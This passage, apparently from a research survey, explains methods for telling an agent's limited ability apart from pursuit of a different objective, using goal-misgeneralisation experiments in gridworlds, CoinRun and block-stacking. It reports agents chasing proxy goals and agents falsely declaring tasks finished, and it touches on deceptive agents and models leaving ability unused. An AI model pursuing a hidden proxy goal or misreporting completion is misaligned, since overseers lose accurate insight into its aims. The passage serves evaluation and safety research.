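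The decoded map also predicted the model's moves less well than the true grid did. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the true grid. Depending on grid size, 61% to 87% of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map were optimal on the true grid. The model evidently had better information than the probe could extract. Arghal and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their method, which reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as optimal, whatever the model believes.

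An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues used activation patching, replacing some of the model's activations with those from a run on a grid where the agent or the goal had moved and the best action was different. Patching one layer at a time changed the model's action in none of 456 attempts. Patching all layers together did change it, but replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so this result doesn't show that the decoded map causes the model's moves.

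Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had more success with the model's written reasoning. When they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the action that originally followed the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action that originally followed the prompt 0.13 to 0.17.

They studied the same model in a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate its beliefs and inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the value it placed on each state. This let them divide the expected regret of each move into two parts. One is the value of perfect information, as in the example with the two doors. The other, the belief-action gap, is the loss compared with the best single move under the agent's own belief:

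$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the agent's actual move, and $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of the state that move leads to. An agent that makes the best move according to a false map has a gap of zero, however bad its route looks.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning therefore made its moves more consistent with its decoded beliefs, even though the probes located its position less accurately afterwards. The estimated values are the weak part of the measurement. In unfamiliar states, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Some of the gap may come from poor estimates of these values.

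Okcu and colleagues also questioned the model about the grid. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. They also tracked its preferred move as it reasoned, and found 161 switches from an optimal move to a suboptimal one. In 66 of them, it correctly answered all six questions about its current situation. The model answered in separate runs, so its answers may not match what it relied on when it moved. But if they do, a false belief about those facts can't explain the switch, and the model had information it failed to use.

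## How can limited ability be told from ability left unused?

An agent that can report a wall in front of it but still walks into it has the information it needs. It may be unable to turn that information into a good move, or it may be able to and fail to do so. Unused ability raises the suspicion that the agent is pursuing a different goal. Limited ability can explain the failure without a different goal, although an agent may have both a limited ability and a different goal.

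### Limits that look like bad habits

Suppose the agent heading for the charging station can plan only three moves ahead. When the station is eight steps away, no three-move plan earns a reward, so all plans look equally good and the agent wanders. Once chance brings it within three steps, it goes straight there. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models, which made short-sighted mistakes early in a task and rarely recovered, even in fully predictable environments. Making the models compare whole sequences of moves greatly reduced the problem.

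Weak memory makes an agent search the same corridor twice or drop a plan halfway. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer tasks, agents chose items haphazardly instead of in order and declared the task finished when items remained. This behaviour could easily be mistaken for a loss of interest. Faulty perception makes an agent choose moves that would be correct if it were one square over, as when the language model stepped into the lava.

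An agent can also fail at carrying out a plan that someone else has given it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. The larger models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had kept a correct total in fewer than half of its runs by turn 15. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and the agent never corrects a mistake, the longest task it can complete half the time is

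$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 at $p = 0.999$. In practice, $p$ also fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into a model's history, it made more mistakes on later turns. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

Mistakes also lead to further mistakes in more realistic work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. A wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from earlier errors in reasoning or planning.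 A bizarre move late in a run may therefore have an ordinary cause many steps earlier. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) likewise describes agents that understand the objective but break it into badly ordered or inefficient steps.

These limits don't depend on the agent's goal, so a low score can't reveal what that goal is. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks where continuing was unsafe or made no sense. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, completed only 21.1% and 17.7% of these tasks, so they looked safer than the others. The paper attributes their low completion rates to limited ability, since all the models often set out to complete such tasks.

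### Scoring an agent against its own ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent's return with the return it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. They define goal-directedness as

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{able}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

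Here $V_{\text{actual}}$ is the agent's average return, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average return from acting at random, and $V_{\text{able}}$ is the highest average return achievable at the agent's measured level of ability. Suppose random actions return 12, the agent's abilities would allow 17, and it returns 15. Its score is $(15-12)/(17-12)$, or 0.6. A second agent also returns 15, but that is the most its abilities allow, so it scores 1. Both agents have a regret of 5 if a perfect player could get 20, but only the first has left ability unused.

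It is hard to estimate how well an agent would do if it used its full ability. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. An agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In one task, the agent has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, and repeated measurements help it choose the tallest ones. If two blocks are 9 and 8 centimetres high, measuring each once puts them in the wrong order about 20% of the time, while averaging nine measurements of each does so less than 1% of the time.

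In a separate subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and Everitt and colleagues record its errors. They then simulate the full task by adding similar errors to the true heights, picking the two blocks that seem tallest, and recording the real height of the resulting tower. The average height over 10,000 simulations is the return to expect from a model that measures as carefully in the full task as in the subtask. Three further tasks, with their own subtasks, involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers despite random disruptions, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with 30 seeds on each task and subtask, using three, four and five blocks.

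Most models fell short of a full score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results were too uncertain to rule out that they were using their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and the length of the conversation did not explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and built a poor tower anyway.

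The score also differed from task performance. No model solved the building task perfectly, but the two leading models scored very high on it because they built as well in the full task as in the subtask. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly in the subtask but no better than the other models in the full task.

If a model has unused ability, encouragement might improve its performance. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first prompt improved its towers and the second made them worse, but even the encouraged model stayed far below its predicted return. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such prompts on five models. Discouragement reliably reduced effort and performance, while promises of money, threats and other incentives had uneven effects.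 Restoring the lost performance with a prompt shows that the model had the ability, but failing to restore it is little evidence either way, because the model may lack the ability or may respond weakly to such prompts.

Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested newer models as managers of an import business for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from noisy weekly reports. A score of 0 means a model did as well as a simple ordering rule that ignores the warning signs, and a score of 1 means it did as well as a reference program that receives the same reports and calculates the probabilities exactly.

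| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The models noticed problems about equally well, usually within a week, but differed widely in what they did next. GPT-5.4 identified freight price spikes, yet in 87% of the scenarios with a spike it never used its option to lock in the price. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to overreact. In all nine scenarios where it did worse than the simple rule, its air freight spending alone exceeded the shortfall. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found a similar gap between reasoning and action in a simpler choice task, where 89% of a model's written rationales were correct but its choices often did not follow them.

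Deb and Krishnan's score has a different denominator from Everitt and colleagues'. It compares the model with an ideal calculator that is given the true probabilities of the simulated world, so GPT-5.4's score of 0.62 reflects both ability it left unused and ability it lacked. To separate the two, an evaluator could tell the model which problems were present and test whether it then placed good orders.

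### What a score below 1 leaves open

An agent that scores 0.6 may have no unused ability, because combining skills may itself be a skill that it lacks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, concludes that agents that can do each part of a task do not reliably succeed at the whole. If the agent in the worked example loses 2 points because it combines its skills badly, its achievable return is 15 instead of 17, and its true score is 1. Everitt and colleagues checked their logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, though in three of the four tasks the researchers had to add a hint before all the models reliably understood that their first idea might not be the best. Difficulty combining skills is a more plausible explanation in long tasks, where errors accumulate in ways that short subtasks can't reveal.

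The agent may also be serving another objective. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. Their score covers only the goal in the prompt and does not show what, if anything, competes with that goal.

A score of 1 does not rule out a rival goal either. The CoinRun agent would have scored well on its training levels, where running to the right also collected the coin. An agent can also raise its score by making less effort in the subtasks. If careless measuring there lowers the predicted return from 17 to 15, an agent that returns 15 on the full task scores 1. Everitt and colleagues therefore have to assume that short subtasks demand less goal-directedness than the full task.

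A clearly negative score is more suspicious, because doing worse than random usually requires either making a systematic mistake or competently pursuing something else, as the agent did when it followed its misleading partner from sphere to sphere.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A second approach is to repeat the task and see whether the agent fails in the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues, who divided errors into bias and variance, summarise the result in a ratio they call error-incoherence:

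$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

If the ratio of variance to total error is 0, the model makes the same error every time, and if it is 1, all the error comes from variation between attempts. The ratio can rise while a model improves. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.03 to 0.005 and variance falls from 0.01 to 0.005, total error drops by three quarters but the ratio doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

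The link between longer reasoning and less consistent errors could mean only that harder questions take longer. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but errors were much less consistent in the longer half. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could still be responsible, since a long argument can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one. The best evidence on cause and effect comes from runs in which the researchers set the reasoning budget. Larger budgets made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore seems to be a sign of inconsistent errors, with little evidence that it causes them.

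The relationship between error consistency and model size is more disputed. Hägele and colleagues tested a family of language models whose errors on the hardest questions became somewhat less consistent as the models grew. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure for minimising a function, and the larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. In a revised summary, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

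Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that the ratio itself can produce the rise. For multiple-choice questions, they show that it is approximately

$$\frac{1 - p_m}{1 - p_g}$$

where $p_m$ is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer and $p_g$ is the share that give the correct one. A model that answers correctly in 8 of 9 attempts gets the maximum of 1, because its most common answer is the correct one. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 8 of 9 attempts and the correct one in the ninth gets only 0.125.

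Over a set of questions, the ratio is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number of wrong attempts. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions out of 100 and is right 90% of the time on the rest. Its ratio is 6/46, or 0.13. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to 10 and is right 95% of the time on the rest, so its ratio is 4.5/14.5, or 0.31. The larger model changes its answers less often but has the higher ratio. Graham and colleagues tried four other measures, including how often two attempts at a question disagree, on hard questions in three model families. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest.

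The ratio correctly describes the errors that remain, as Hägele and colleagues intended, but it does not show that larger models behave more erratically overall.

There is also a dispute about what bias shows about an agent's goals. The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a propensity. The smaller networks in the imitation experiment were biased because they couldn't follow the procedure, and nobody would call them misaligned. Replying under the post, one of the study's authors questioned the distinction, since a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way and a lack of ability can cause such a tendency. That position is reasonable for predicting the next failure, but a developer choosing a remedy needs the distinction. A map will help an agent that can't find the station, but it won't change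 the objective of one that prefers the tile.

The same post describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model is almost perfectly incoherent by this measure but very rarely wrong, so the ratio does not show that it lacks a harmful goal. The author replied that the inconsistency is still reassuring, because any unintended behaviour would differ between attempts, and that a deceptive agent would show up as bias.

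Varied failures don't rule out a rival goal, because an agent may pursue one without reaching it reliably. Suppose an agent heads for a blue tile instead of its assigned target in every episode, but navigates so badly that it reaches the tile in only 30% of them and ends up on various other squares in the rest. An evaluator should therefore check whether the failures cluster around the tile, as well as how much they vary.

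### Varying the difficulty, the help and the number of attempts

If limited planning causes the detour, it should become rarer on easier levels with the same goal, whereas an agent that values the blue tile should still visit it when the route to the station is obvious. Arghal and colleagues' language model fits the limited-planning explanation, since it was perfect on open floor and poor in mazes. In *OS-Marathon*, the best agent completed 16.22% of the easier tasks and 6.83% of the harder ones.

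Moving the station is a bad way to change the difficulty, because it also changes how much reward the detour loses. With $\gamma = 0.95$, four extra steps lose about 0.18 of the station's reward when it is two steps away and 0.07 when it is 20 steps away. If the tile stays near the start, an agent that values the tile at 0.1 on arrival will skip it on the small map and visit it on the large one, just as an agent with limited planning might. A better way is to leave the station in place and add dead ends that make the shortest route harder to find without lengthening it.

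The evaluator can also supply the ability that seems to be missing, for example by drawing the shortest route on the floor. The agent should then stop making the detour if it simply couldn't find the route, but if it values the tile it should keep visiting it, perhaps more often if the drawing makes the tile easier to find. An agent trained by reinforcement learning will need some practice before it can use the drawing, so the evaluator must decide how much practice is too much, as with Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning criterion.

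Language models can use help immediately, so one way to test for a missing ability is to supply it and see whether the model then succeeds. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes repeating the relevant information just before the model's decision, to see whether the model had lost track of it, and also giving the model a way to ask for more information. The post suggests that failures which persist in both tests reflect a problem with the model's values, and predicts that there will be few, but it reports no experiment. Sinha and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about attributing those failures to values, since their models had both the plan and the knowledge and still failed. If help works, it shows which ability was missing, but a model that still fails may lack an ability that the help didn't supply.

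Repeating the task shows whether the agent can ever do it. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks in software such as calendars and spreadsheets, with three attempts per task. Across all pairs of model and task, 12.5% always ended in success, 65% always ended in failure, and 22.5% had mixed results. In the mixed cases, the model had enough ability to succeed at least once. Its failed runs drifted away from the tools that successful runs typically used, but the difference became detectable only about three quarters of the way through. Rahman and colleagues put more weight on the first mistake. The two findings are compatible because Lee's measure records only which tools a model used, and a model can make a serious mistake with the right tool.

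Three attempts are too few to establish that an agent can't do a task. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail all three attempts in about 51% of cases, but will fail 30 in a row in only about 0.1%. Many of the models that always failed in Lee's data may therefore have been able to succeed occasionally.

Variation between attempts can also be harmless. Graham and colleagues point out that a coherent agent may answer a question differently each time because the question is ambiguous or the agent has no preference. They wrote 175 questions to rule out both causes and asked each one 20 times. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 distinct positions per question. A competent agent may also use both of two equally short routes through a grid, so an evaluator should compare the returns of repeated attempts before treating a change of route as an error.

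## Which behavioural tests reveal a different objective?

An agent with an objective of its own should follow its target when the target moves. If an evaluator puts the blue tile on the other side of the route, an agent that values the tile should go to the new position by a sensible path, even in a layout it has never seen. Most of the ordinary causes don't predict this. Random steps, an entropy bonus, risk aversion, poor information and limited ability each predict that the detour will change when someone changes that cause. The evaluator can therefore move the suspected target and leave everything else alone, or change a suspected cause and leave the target alone. (An agent that steps on the tile to read a sign will also follow the tile if the sign moves with it, so the evaluator has to move the two separately.)

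### Levels where the goals diverge

Moving a target is informative only if the two goals call for different behaviour in the new level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define such distinguishing levels formally. Let $R$ be the intended reward function, $\tilde R$ the suspected proxy and $\theta$ a level. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

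$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A test is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the highest achievable intended return by more than a chosen margin $C$.

Suppose the agent's objective gives 1 for reaching the charging station and 0.3 for the first visit to the blue tile, with $\gamma = 0.95$. If the tile lies on the straight route, an agent that values only the station would take the same eight steps, so the test can't distinguish the two objectives. If the tile is two squares to the side, the detour is worth 0.80 under the agent's objective and the straight walk 0.70, so the agent should make the detour. At three squares the detour is worth 0.73, which still favours it, but at four it is worth only 0.67, so the agent should walk straight to the station. An evaluator who tested only the four-square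 case would therefore miss that the agent values the tile.

The formal definition of a distinguishing level suits training better than testing. Suppose a mouse should find cheese in a maze, and the suspected proxy is reaching the top left corner. If walls cut off the corner, every policy does equally well on the proxy, including policies that avoid the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing. But a mouse trying to reach the corner could still run into the cheese by accident on that level. Levels where no single route serves both goals make better tests.

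### The two-sided check

An agent may earn a low return on distinguishing levels, where the intended and proxy goals differ, because it can't navigate them rather than because it has the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore look for both a high return where the goals agree and a high proxy return with a low intended return where they differ. An agent that couldn't navigate the distinguishing levels would score badly on both goals there.

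They applied the check to three environments, all of them randomly generated mazes of 13 by 13 squares:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish.
- Keys and Chests is based on the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, and the proxy is to collect keys. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

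With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. These thresholds are a poor guide to other tasks. In Cheese on a Dish, for example, the researchers encouraged the agent to learn the proxy by including six copies of the dish's position in its observations.

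Below the thresholds, the agents did well on non-distinguishing levels and earned a high proxy return on distinguishing ones, so a loss of ability can't be the main explanation for their low intended return. Agents trained only on distinguishing levels provide a useful reference, since a perfect score is impossible when some test levels have no solution. Their results also show why the check needs both measures. In Keys and Chests, these agents did badly on levels with few keys and many chests, which they had never seen in training.

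### Finding levels without guessing the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a training method that can be used when an evaluator doesn't know which proxy to look for. A program called the adversary searches for training levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning its return is far below the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of those levels and the mouse has to learn to find the cheese. They prove that if the agent observes the whole layout, and its worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels.

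In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the cheese when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method edited levels as well as selecting them, and calculated the best achievable return exactly. It remained effective in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

Without the exact calculation, the adversary had to estimate regret by comparing the agent's current return with its best past return on that level. In Keys and Chests, an agent seldom achieves a high return by chance when chests are rare, so the estimate was too low on the distinguishing levels. With this estimate, the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

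The same kind of search could help to test a finished agent, but it would also find levels that are merely difficult, so the evaluator would still have to apply the two-sided check to each level it found. The search should look for high regret and not just low return. When the researchers tried an adversary that minimised return, about 80% of the levels it stored for Cheese in the Corner were unsolvable under most training mixes, and an evaluator can learn nothing about the agent's goal from unsolvable levels.

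Testing one new position for the target isn't enough either. The researchers took one agent from each training configuration, kept the walls and the starting square fixed, and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Some agents found the cheese in most positions but failed in others. If an evaluator moves the blue tile only once and the agent doesn't follow, the new position could be one where the agent fails to find its target.

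### Goal-seeking or a fixed rule?

One can also test whether an agent's path looks like the pursuit of any goal at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this test into a calculation that compares two explanations of a path $\tau$: either a device produced it or an agent did. A device reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule, possibly with some randomness. In the paper's grid, the rule depends only on the device's last move and the kind of square in front of it. An agent, in the paper's sense, takes a shortest path to some goal, except for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its moves.

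Each explanation assigns the path a probability. For agents, this is an average over possible goals $g$ and over all values of $\varepsilon$:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_g P(g)\int_0^1 p(\tau \mid g, \varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

The probability for devices is a similar average over rules. If the two explanations are equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) + p_{\text{device}}(\tau)}$$

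Orseau and colleagues tried this on paths they had laid out by hand. Their test classified running in circles and following walls as the behaviour of a device, and going straight to a coloured balloon as that of an agent. It also classified a 66-step path to a balloon 36 steps away as an agent's, at odds of about 98,000 to 1, because a simple rule was very unlikely to lead there. A route can therefore be good evidence of a goal even when it is nearly twice as long as necessary.

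Langosco and colleagues used the method to check their definition of goal misgeneralisation. They generated four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid. In the results below, a smaller number in the middle columns means the explanation makes the path more probable.

| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agent}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{device}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
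| Shortest path to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method separated the misgeneralising policy from the one that had lost its ability. It correctly gave the misgeneralising policy the same probability as the two successful ones, since all three pursue a goal competently. Only the misgeneralising policy's low return on the intended objective shows that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

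This tests the definition on clean examples, because the researchers scripted the paths rather than taking them from trained networks. A real agent that pursues a proxy clumsily would be harder to classify. The calculation also doesn't show why an agent takes a purposeful detour. An agent that avoids a cliff, or a wall that exists only in its own map, may follow an efficient path to some point and so appear to have its goal there.

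### The problem of priors

The result of a behavioural test depends on which goals the evaluator considers and how plausible they seem beforehand. Orseau and colleagues show this with a path that heads for one balloon, then turns and goes to another. The path was far more probable for an agent than for a device if they allowed the agent to switch goals, but the device was the better explanation if they didn't.

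The blue tile raises the same problem. On open floor, two moves in the twelve-step detour are wrong for an agent heading only for the station. Under the formula above, such an agent would take this path with a probability of about 1 in 20,600. For an agent that wants to visit the tile and then the station, all twelve moves are right, and the probability is 1 in 832. One detour therefore multiplies the odds of the tile goal over the station goal by about 25. But the agent could have stopped at many other squares, so an evaluator might reasonably have started by treating "only the station" as 100 times as plausible as "this tile, then the station". "Only the station" would then still be about four times as plausible after the detour.

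The method also scales badly, because the evaluator has to work out the best behaviour for every candidate goal. A 20-by-20 grid has at most 400 goals of a single square, but nearly 160,000 of two squares in a given order. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that useful priors over objectives are hard to define.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid having to describe devices. They measure how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than guessing uniformly would:

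$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is a policy that pursues the goal with a degree of competence set by $\beta$. A mouse that chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

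In a small grid with a cliff, the score fell towards zero as the share of random actions rose from 10% to 90%. So an agent with a definite goal can look aimless while it is still exploring, which is a good reason to switch exploration off before using a measure like this. The score can also be misleadingly high, because any policy that always takes the same action in the same state gets the maximum if the candidate goals can refer to the actions themselves.

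MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment may distinguish true goals from spurious ones, because a true goal should still predict behaviour after the change. They leave this to future work, but the CoinRun experiments had already done essentially the same thing by hand.

### Narrowing down the proxy

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin always at the end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still ran to the end. To estimate how often an agent that ignored coins would touch one by accident, the researchers treated the coin as invisible and counted how often the agent would have hit it. The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline implied, so they may have been weakly attracted to it.

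The end of a level is far to the right and has a wall, and an agent might pursue either feature. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. An agent pursuing the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The true rate of stopping is therefore probably below about 3%.

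An evaluator relying on the agent's value estimates would have reached the opposite answer. The critic gave its highest values just before the agent passed through the wall. In a separate comparison using 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The actor and critic had learned different proxies, so to predict what an agent will do, an evaluator should test its behaviour even when its value estimates are available.

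The permeable wall test rules out "go to the wall" as the agent's objective, but "move right" could still be a goal or a habit. Training episodes ended at the coin beside the wall, so the agent had no experience of anything beyond the wall. An agent with only a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would behave the same way. To tell the two apart, a tester could build a level where the agent must first walk a long way left to get further right. An agent with the goal would take the detour, while one with only the habit would get stuck.

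A target can also have several visible features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases where the red line blocked the way to it (102 trials). In Brown and Young's mazes, however, shape usually influenced choices more than colour. Either the colour or the shape of a blue tile could therefore attract an agent, so an evaluator should also try a blue object that isn't a tile and a tile that isn't blue.

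### Dawdling that turned out to be systematic

When an agent in Keys and Chests wanders through the maze before opening the last chest, a goal of collecting keys explains the delay better than slowness or poor training. An agent that was merely slow would pick up some keys and miss others, but Langosco and colleagues' agents collected them all and sometimes even chased the key icons in the inventory display.

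Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this by recording the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. No test level had more than three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys had collected some it couldn't use. The averages rose where the intended return fell, as the proxy returns did in the other two environments.

Even for an agent that wants only chests, the quickest plan may be to fetch two keys before opening a chest if the keys lie close together. Finding the best return on a level required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. An observer judging by eye could easily mistake an efficient plan for an attraction to keys.

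Collecting surplus keys also reduces the agent's reward very little. Both groups trained with $\gamma = 0.999$, so spending ten extra steps on a key reduces the value of the remaining chests by only about 1%, unless the episode runs out of time. An agent can therefore pursue keys strongly and consistently while losing little reward, so regret alone doesn't show how firmly it holds a wrong goal.

### A control for the blue tile

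Suppose an agent steps on the blue tile in 30 of 100 episodes. That rate is high only if the agent would step on other squares in the same position less often. To check this, an evaluator can generate 200 layouts, each with a tile two squares to the side of the direct route, blue in half the layouts and grey in the other half. The grey tile is the control, so it should match the blue one in everything except colour, including distance from the route, how often it is on the left and how easy it is to see.

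If the agent steps on 30 of the 100 blue tiles and 28 of the 100 grey ones, it is probably wandering. If it steps on 30 blue tiles and 6 grey ones, the colour evidently attracts it. The uncertainty in the difference between two such rates is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of layouts of each kind. This gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well:

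| Blue tiles visited | Grey tiles visited | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 2 points | −11 to 15 points |
| 30 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 24 points | 14 to 34 points |

The test found no sign of an attraction to blue, but it doesn't rule one out, because the interval for 30 against 28 is wide enough to include a moderate attraction. The evaluator would need about 1,300 layouts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points at these rates.

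The calculation also assumes that each episode provides independent evidence. If the 100 blue episodes came from only ten layouts, and the agent took the same route every time it saw a given layout, the evaluator would really have ten observations. Testing many colours creates another problem. With 20 colours and no real preferences, about one will appear to differ from its control at the 95% level by chance, so the evaluator should repeat any surprising result on new layouts. (Even a clear result describes only the agent tested, and another training run might produce an agent without the attraction.)

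Comparing the blue and grey tiles with an unmarked square in the same position would reveal whether the agent is drawn to coloured tiles in general. A grey tile alone can't show this, because an agent that visits 30 blue tiles and 28 grey ones might be drawn to both. If it steps on the unmarked square in only 6 of 100 layouts, wandering doesn't explain its visits to the tiles.

### Attraction or distraction

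An agent that steps on 30 blue tiles and only 6 grey ones is responding to blue, but blue tiles may not be part of its objective. They may be distractors, which disturb the agent's choice of moves without being something it tries to reach. Arghal and colleagues use "distractor" for the useless key that their language model sometimes collected.

The grids with two equally short paths had matched controls with the key removed. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but its share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key (76.0% compared with 74.3%). With about 100 runs per condition, chance could easily produce a four-point difference in success. The paths with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average, and the researchers attribute the difference between them to the key's influence. But the model chose its moves partly at random, so two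 runs on the same keyless grid would also differ. Judging the key's effect requires comparing the 65.6% with the overlap between such repeated runs.

A wall can help show whether the blue tile is a goal or a distractor. The evaluator can build one alongside the direct route, between it and the tile, with an opening at each end. The agent can still visit the tile and reach the station in twelve steps, but only if it turns off at the start, well before it is level with the tile. An agent that values the tile should do this, whereas one that is merely distracted by it is more likely to set off along the route, then stop or push against the wall when the tile is beside it. To check that the agent can get around such a wall, the evaluator should also test it with the station behind the wall.

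Another test is to vary the tile's distance from the route. By the earlier calculation, an agent that values the tile at 0.3 should visit it when it is up to three squares from the route and ignore it at four. In a real agent the change would probably be gradual, but it should depend on the number of extra steps. If the tile is only a distractor, its pull is more likely to depend on how close or visible it is. The evaluator can vary the number of steps separately by adding walls that lengthen the walk to the tile without hiding it.

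Choices between several objects can show whether the attraction fits into a wider pattern. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

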